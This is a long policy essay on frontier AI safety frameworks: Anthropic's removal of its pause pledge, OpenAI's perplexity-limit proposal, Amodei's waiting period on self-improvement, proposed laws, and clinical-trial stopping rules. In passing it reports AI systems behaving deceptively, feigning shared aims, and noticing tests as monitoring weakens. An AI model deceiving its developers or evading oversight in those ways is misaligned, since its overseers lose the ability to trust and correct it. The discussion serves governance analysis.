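OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than the one in Anthropic's second edition, because a release is public, whereas "about to pass" requires a guess about another laboratory. OpenAI must also announce the change, which exposes it to criticism, the kind of penalty Lohmann thinks makes a commitment hold.

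The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If a rival has already released a model that helps criminals break into networks, a looser safeguard at OpenAI may add little to the danger, so the condition is easiest to meet after the rival has done most of the harm. OpenAI also makes this assessment itself. The requirement to stay more protective doesn't set a fixed minimum either, because the standard drops when the least careful rival weakens its safeguards.

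In the same edition, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to be handled through usage rules and misuse investigations. Karnofsky had listed cheap, effective persuasion among his six candidate tripwires the year before. OpenAI did not cite competition as a reason, and persuasion may not have met its new criteria for close tracking.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow development without help from regulators.

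### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. The worry is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace.

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had argued for such a change since February 2025. He agrees that a pause by one company alone would probably do harm, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. But he says the revision was mainly a response to design flaws in the old policy, and he denies that any recent news about regulation or risk prompted it.

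Karnofsky thought one flaw in the pledge was that it put pressure on the people assessing risk. They knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds might force the company to stop for a long time. He had felt this pressure, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable call. A rule with a severe response can thus make its own indicator less reliable. Anthropic's growing difficulty in ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold, as with Claude Opus 4.6, fits this worry.

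He also thought the policy misdirected effort. Level 3 had worked fairly well as a goal. Making a model resist jailbreaks required researchers, product teams and outside partners to cooperate, and he doubted that Anthropic would have managed it without the policy. Level 4 worked less well, because staff saw no realistic way to protect the weights from states within a couple of years. They could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that models wouldn't reach the threshold soon. The focus on weight theft may also have taken effort from ordinary security work that would have helped against many threats.

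A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts it would, because a developer can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. He thinks a company that paused during such a period would look alarmist.

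This is a good argument against a pledge to stop as soon as safety is in doubt. It is weaker against a shorter or narrower promise, such as a fixed delay for outside review before a company trains its next model. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

### Promises and the people who relied on them

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, but he still considers the change a broken promise. The earlier exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a rival that had gone first or was about to. He argues that Anthropic is now prepared to cross a dangerous threshold first.

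Anthropic had always said it could revise the policy, so the dispute is about what its staff led others to expect. In 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, rebuked a critic who had questioned when it would pause, and pointed to the pledge in bold type. Hubinger later said he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board used the same image in February 2026 to describe what the new policy avoided.

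Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that people need commitments most when conditions turn unfavourable. He also claimed that Anthropic had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He said that the first policy and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a much more ironclad commitment than the company later kept, and that this showed poor judgement. He thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, though less than earlier talk of not pushing AI capabilities forward. He disagreed about regulation, because the voluntary rules were supposed to make laws more likely by showing that such rules could work. His argument has some support, since Williams and Freund credit the companies'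 frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

These accounts are good evidence that some people relied on the pledge. Nobody has shown how many did, or which job, investment or law would have been different without it. But in Kydland and Prescott's analysis, a commitment is valuable because people rely on it, and the people who relied on this one lose when the company changes course.

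Habryka believes the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should answer for having published it. Thezvi likewise does not ask Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to treat the broken commitment, rather than what Anthropic should do next. The defenders mostly ask whether the new policy will reduce risk, while the critics also ask what consequences a company should face for breaking its word. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that a looser one is worse. But thezvi points out that the expectation of anger enforced the rule.

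Some critics go further and conclude that a promise dropped before it could take effect was never a commitment. That is too strong for the policy as a whole, because level 3 changed what many teams worked on, but it is closer to the truth about the pledge to pause. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and the company removed the pledge before it had to pause for such a model.

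Painter told TIME he was also concerned that, without the clear line, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. He called this "frog-boiling".

Thezvi expected Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to continue almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 may meet that test, depending on whether six weeks counts as extended.

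### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They worried most that without the pledge to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits high risk but justifies deployment would not cause the same reaction.

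They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception in the old policy had made the pledge conditional. They thought Anthropic's alternatives were to stop and fall behind, or to keep the pledge and use the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate its own contribution to the risk. They preferred an open change with more reporting to either.

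Williams and Freund still list serious weaknesses. Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and the conditions for outside review are narrow. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Several companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they fear that others will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

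Their comparison is persuasive if the old pledge was bound to fail, but they do not consider the alternative of a narrower pledge with a fixed length.

### Judging new models by old rules

When a company rewrites its thresholds as models improve, outsiders can lose track of how much they have changed. One proposed remedy is a "retroactive" if-then commitment, in which a developer asks what rule it would have written several years ago and applies the safeguards that rule would have required. Someone writing in 2020 might have demanded a pause as soon as an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI systems have since done such things, so under the proposal companies should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards.

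Nobody wrote the 2020 rule in 2020, so anyone choosing it today knows what models went on to do and can pick the threshold that gives the answer they want. An old rule can also be a bad one. Anthropic's 2023 rule required level 3 protection for any model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. A year later the company decided that those abilities did not need such strong protection.

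Rules that a company did publish make a fairer test. Between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for a model that compresses two years of AI progress into one stayed much the same, but the required response changed a great deal. Version 2.2 would have required at least level 4 security, designed to stop theft by states. Under version 3.0, such a model triggers Anthropic's roadmap projects, including ambitious security research and complete logs of AI development, as well as outside review of the company's Risk Reports. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress was close to this threshold, although METR used a different measure and baseline.

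A developer could publish such a comparison with every major model, stating what each earlier edition would have required and why it no longer applies. This would take little effort and would not force anyone to follow a mistaken rule.

### Competition, better knowledge or poor drafting

Much of the 2024 revision reflects what Anthropic learned from a year of trouble with test schedules and buffers. Anthropic also made one rule stricter by requiring evidence that a model was well below each threshold. Better knowledge is a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic removed cyber operations from the policy just before it restricted a model because of that model's cyber abilities.

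Poor drafting best explains the repeated changes to the threshold on automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic introduced the threshold in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, merged it in 3.0, and redefined it in 3.1 and again in 3.4. Version 2.2 included a calculation for the higher of its two thresholds, which was two years of progress in one year. Effective compute had grown roughly 35-fold a year, so this meant growth of 35 × 35, or about a thousandfold. Version 3.0 kept the wording about two years of progress in one but left out the calculation.

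In July 2026 Anthropic settled another ambiguity by specifying that the threshold is crossed only if overall progress accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI has doubled the speed of research but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and admits that this has proven difficult to define. Both redefinitions in 2026 excluded cases that some readers would have counted, so poor drafting gave the company room to choose the more convenient meaning.

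Anthropic gave competition as its reason for removing the pledge to pause, and the pattern of changes fits that explanation. It mostly tightened duties to report and consult, and mostly loosened those that could delay a model. Learning from experience alone would probably have produced a more even mixture. However, Thomas says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, before Claude Opus 4 and more than a year before publication. That supports Karnofsky's account of a long-standing design problem. It also means Anthropic published two further editions containing terms for a pause while some of its staff were working on a replacement.

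The causes probably reinforced each other. Because Anthropic never defined level 4, nobody could say how long a pause to reach it would last, and an open-ended pause is especially hard to accept when rivals are a few months behind. If rivals' conduct was decisive, Anthropic should be willing to restore a firm pledge once they accept the same one, whereas it should be able to write a narrower pledge without waiting for them if the drafting was at fault.

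## Rules that would bind several developers at once

If every leading developer accepted a pledge to pause, Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its own would no longer apply. The developers can't reach such an agreement by signing one another's frameworks, because the frameworks differ too much. Anterola and colleagues note that METR found thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine of twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

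A company that binds only itself can choose its tests, interpret the results and decide what happens next, but its rivals have little reason to trust any of those steps. A shared rule therefore needs an indicator that means the same thing at every company, a way for others to verify the measurement, and a consequence that a company can't waive for itself after crossing the threshold.

### A limit on perplexity

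On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common indicator in a post for OpenAI. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data, and a lower figure is better. To calculate it, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

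log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, so on average its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options.

Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. The table's conversions assume natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

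| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model behind the mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open problems |
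| Next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks progress on this one measure explains most of the abilities that have surprised developers. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by the dangers a model could pose, and tests for those dangers. A perplexity limit would instead mark a point beyond which developers should expect abilities they haven't thought to test for. But developers couldn't tell from perplexity which safeguards a model will need.

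Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out. He expects that as models enter the next window, the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well and the models will become more aware that they are being tested. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses one.

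He thinks this could become urgent in 2027, because AI might then find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining, much as it suddenly began to solve mathematical problems. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. But Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Developers can't break the rule until they agree on the limit and define the milestone at which it takes effect.

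### What a perplexity limit would have missed

OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

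If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go clearly below GPT-4's score without better monitoring, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2 without reaching the limit. The agreement might have delayed GPT-4.5, a larger model that improved on the measure, while the reasoning models went ahead. Yet OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High rating in biology in July 2025, during this period of flat scores.

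The measure would have been more informative in 2026. Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further improvement from there to OpenAI's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

Pachocki acknowledges the gap. One of his four caveats is that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A firm limit could widen the gap, because a developer that reached it could move computing power from pretraining to reasoning. He proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and the other measurements would have to cover whatever later training adds.

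He also warns that scores are hard to compare between companies because they train and test on different data. Mowshowitz adds that they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 230 for each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 270, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.85. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. He doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, but he doesn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of text for the test.

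Developers could solve the tokenizer problem by scoring each character instead of each token. They would still need a common text, and somebody would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

Pachocki also concedes that predicting text isn't a task anyone cares about in itself. He adds that no model can predict real text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. A model that went from 0.80 to 0.70 would have removed half of its avoidable error if that minimum were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced limits could allow larger and larger jumps.

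Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects gains from more efficient training. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if readers can at first compare only models from the same company. That would help outsiders follow each company's pace. A common limit would require scores that are comparable across companies, since a 0.70 at OpenAI and a 0.70 at Google may describe very different models.

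### OpenAI's proposal for an agreement between companies

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in a joint post that proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A News reports that they warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

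Altman and Brockman want the limits on superintelligence to rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman would measure progress by other evaluations and by perplexity, which they describe as their closest approximation of a model's IQ.

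They argue that without common standards, a company that slows down can't know whether others are doing the same, but their post doesn't provide a way to find out. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the post leaves open where the first limit lies, who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The post also gives governments no specific role. Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI takes them from its own internal code.

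### Amodei's waiting period and the power to block

Hours earlier, Dario Amodei had published his own plan, which relies on legislation. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants it slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks of internal training and use as well as of released models, and disclose serious incidents.
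- Public agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A new model could not help to improve its successors' abilities for the first 60 to 90 days.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of highly capable models that did not meet safety standards.

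NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) gives this account of the last element. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. Under either description, Amodei's proposal would take the decision to proceed away from the company, which neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's does.

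The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Amodei thinks no company should attempt "full" recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would stop the cycle from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build another. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

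To see when such a wait matters, suppose a successor takes 180 days to build with help from existing models, and the newest model could speed up the work. Staff work at the old speed during the wait.

| Wait | Time to build the successor if the new model doubles the speed | If it makes the work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
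| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If w is the wait and s the speed-up, the delay is w × (1 − 1/s), as long as the wait is shorter than the whole project. The rule therefore adds little delay while AI helps only a little. As AI takes over more of the work, the delay approaches the full length of the wait, and no generation can follow another in a couple of weeks. The rule works without agreement on how fast AI research is going, which makes it attractive after the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

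Anthropic has begun testing the idea with a 14-day wait. The wait applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier, but not to safety work. It would delay the successor by only a week in the table's first case, so the trial is better evidence of whether a company can operate such a rule than of the downsides of a 90-day wait.

The definitions will probably cause trouble. A developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none of them produced a new frontier model. The exemption for safety is also hard to limit, since a model that helps an alignment team find errors in training code may also make the next model more capable. An inspector would need to see which model the staff were using and for what. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this, if companies gave them the access he describes.

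Amodei's plan is weaker on the indicator. A regulator with the power to block models would need some way to decide which ones to block. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common one. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers tests of abilities to perplexity without naming a concrete alternative.

### Translating different thresholds into one

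Anterola and colleagues try to set a common threshold for misuse by working out what the companies' existing thresholds share. They propose a minimum that every company must meet and a shared procedure for measuring it. Any company could still adopt a stricter threshold.

In cybersecurity, they find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its level by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much expected harm the model adds, so the same model could be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all, so a common minimum is currently realistic only at about the High level.

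A regulator could use estimates of yearly harm (attempts times chance of success times harm per success) to calculate how much harm a model adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 100,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly harm without AI is $500 million. If a model available through a public service raises the number of attempts to 120,000 and the success rate to 1.5 percent, the harm rises to $900 million, so the model adds $400 million.

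The factor for the release method is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for release to selected users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. If the factor for open weights is 3, releasing this model openly would add $1.2 billion in harm a year. Under a limit of $1 billion a year, the developer could offer the model as a service but could not publish its weights.

The regulator can also convert the limit on harm into a capability threshold that testers can check. With 120,000 attempts, the model would add $1 billion in harm through a public service if it raised the success rate to 2.5 percent. The threshold is about 1.4 percent for open weights, and about 6.4 percent for access limited to selected users if that access has a factor of 0.3. The same limit therefore sets a different threshold for each type of release, and a developer can't avoid the strictest one by describing its model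 differently.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figures. If criminals already make twice as many attempts and the model again adds a fifth, the threshold for the public service falls from 2.5 to about 1.7 percent. Anterola and colleagues use about $500 billion a year for the world's existing cyber losses, while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. They think the best public evidence on the success rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but the simulation can't show how often real attacks would succeed.

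For automated research, they would have an assessor measure AI progress, establish the normal trend and determine whether a model breaks it. They say this already covers the language of all three companies. METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that establishing the normal trend will be the difficult step, because the study's result depended on which years counted as normal.

The method would make thresholds comparable and open to audit. It leaves enforcement to an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences, but no such body exists yet.

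### What developers already have to do

Developers already have some duties concerning their own thresholds. They may have to publish a framework, follow it, or let someone outside the company audit it.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, though, and each company decides what is intolerable.

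Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law require developers to publish safety frameworks, along with system cards that evaluate the abilities and risks of their frontier models. These laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Anterola and colleagues report that both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as starting at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, so the laws also cover much smaller dangers.

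SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may change the framework, but has to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. For companies with revenue in the tens of billions, the fine is tiny next to the cost of a delayed launch, though a public finding that a company had broken its own rule might hurt it more.

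The law's effect also depends on which document it applies to. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to thezvi, this shows that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. A developer that faces penalties for missing its own targets has a reason to put modest targets in the legal document and ambitious ones in a document nobody can enforce.

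The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must give their framework to the EU's AI Office, which supervises them, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they have set themselves beforehand.

Outside audits are the least developed of these duties. Anthropic says its proposed federal law goes further than California's and New York's laws because it would make developers regularly engage independent evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls and an external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the economic case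 for stronger rules, arguing that self-regulation leaves the judgement to company executives. It proposes that Congress make Anthropic wait to sell shares until a public authority can stop a deployment.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would separate two kinds of audit. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework, followed as written, was adequate. With wording such as "sufficiently minimize", an auditor who checks only compliance could confirm only that OpenAI's leaders had made the required judgement, while an assessor of adequacy could find that the judgement was wrong.

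### Competition law, China and regulatory capture

Competition law is an obstacle to any agreement between companies. Rivals generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes what he requested as an antitrust waiver. Altman and Brockman's plan seems more exposed to this problem than a statute would be, because it rests on an agreement between competitors.

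Chinese developers are harder to bind. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, where a new model doubles the speed of research, a developer without a waiting period would gain three to four months a year on one that waited 60 to 90 days. That could erase a six-month lead within two years. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, and seeking an agreement with China where possible.

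The New Indian Express column argues that this is unlikely to work. It cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. On this view, Amodei should put more weight on sharing incident data with Beijing. Export controls could still gain time by lengthening the lead, even if they didn't change what the follower wants.

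The column's point about verification is stronger. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. Later arms treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but an agreement with China would need inspectors there too.

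Other critics fear that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules for laboratories with many lawyers let incumbents "close the club" behind them, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the first complaint. Its strictest duties would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. But Amuse on X argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could hold back a competitor as effectively as a ban, and wants the rules to guarantee that a new company can get an assessment before its money runs out. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes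 for Congress, examine the assessor market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have a government agency review the most advanced models. Developers would then not have to wait for a private assessor, but they could face delays at the agency.

Some lawmakers think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that its risk reports and audits would constrain a company determined to game them. He points out that leading developers already test their models before release, and that the open question is what happens when a model fails.

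## Controlled studies of stopping rules and of human override

Medical researchers who plan to look at results before a trial ends write down in advance which results would make them stop. They have done this for decades, so others have been able to compare hundreds of trials and measure how stopping early distorts the findings. Economists have studied what happens when managers and judges override a rule's recommendation.

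### Five looks at the same data

In a trial that gives half the patients a new drug and half a placebo, investigators usually call a difference between the groups significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. A useless drug then has a 5 percent chance of appearing to make a difference, provided the investigators test only once. If they test five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14 percent. It would be 23 percent if the tests were independent, but each test includes the patients from the earlier ones. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports the same problem in simulations, with error rates above 8 percent for two tests and 11 percent for four.

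The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Investigators calculate a statistic z, the observed difference divided by its standard error, and with a single test they need a z of at least 1.96. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out, the critical value falls with the square root of the amount of data. With K equally spaced looks, the value at look k is

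c × √(K/k)

where c is the number that keeps the total risk of a false finding at 5 percent. For five looks, c is 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data | Critical value of z | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Early results vary widely because they come from few patients. At the first look, both the standard error and the critical value are √5 times as large as at the last, so the observed difference must be five times as large to stop the trial. If a difference of 5 percentage points in the death rate is just enough at the last look, the first look requires 25. Only a very large effect can end the trial early, and the final test is almost as easy to pass as a single test would be.

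The Pocock method sets the same critical value, about 2.41, at every look. This makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs a final p-value below about 0.016, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* shows. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires little adjustment by comparison. A trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, needed 560 patients instead of 546 to allow for two interim analyses.

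Investigators must choose the boundary before the trial starts. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* says they can leave the dates of the interim analyses open if they specify how much of the 5 percent risk of a false positive they may use up by the time a given share of the data is in. A fixed end also matters. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 continues until the data clearly favour one of two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that the test may never finish if the truth lies between the two.

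### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the resulting inference that a drug that suppressed the extra beats should save lives.

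Several drugs suppressed these extra heartbeats. One was flecainide, which US regulators approved in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. But safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease, and *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* gives this as the reason for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. The trial compared flecainide and two other drugs, encainide and moricizine, with a placebo. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The investigators checked that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or the placebo.

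In April 1989, after an average of ten months of follow-up, the committee monitoring the trial saw that more patients were dying on encainide or flecainide than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. In their preliminary report that year, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo (3.0 percent). Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on the placebo. In the fuller count that Echt and colleagues published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

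The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. A second trial, of moricizine, also ended early because more patients died on the drug. The results restricted the use of flecainide for decades.

An earlier, smaller trial had contained a similar warning. Cowley and colleagues gave 48 patients lorcainide, a related drug, and 47 a placebo. Within six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on the placebo. Among those still available for heart recordings, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo, and the researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses the case to show how measuring a drug's effect only in the remaining patients can mislead.

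### Why a separate committee decides, and why it has discretion

While a drug trial is running, an independent committee usually reviews the results for each group, and the sponsor does not see them. The sponsor has money at stake, and its investigators may have spent years on the idea being tested. Doctors who knew the interim results might also stop enrolling patients or treat the two groups differently, which would bias the comparison. In a Ugandan trial of transfusions of leucoreduced and other blood for cancer patients, for example, the committee consisted of a haematologist, a methodologist and a biostatistician, none of them affiliated with the study (*A randomized control trial to compare mortality in recipients of leucoreduced...*).

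Published trial reports don't always show whether the monitoring committee was independent. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) examined 91 trials that had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work. Of these, 64 reported having a monitoring committee, but only 21 stated that no representative of the sponsor was a member.

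When results cross the boundary, the committee considers whether to recommend stopping but is not required to recommend it, so the boundary is not strictly a tripwire. One reason for this discretion is that a boundary applies to a single number. The committee can also consider side effects, missing data and the results of other trials, or decide that patients need several more years of follow-up to show whether a benefit lasts.

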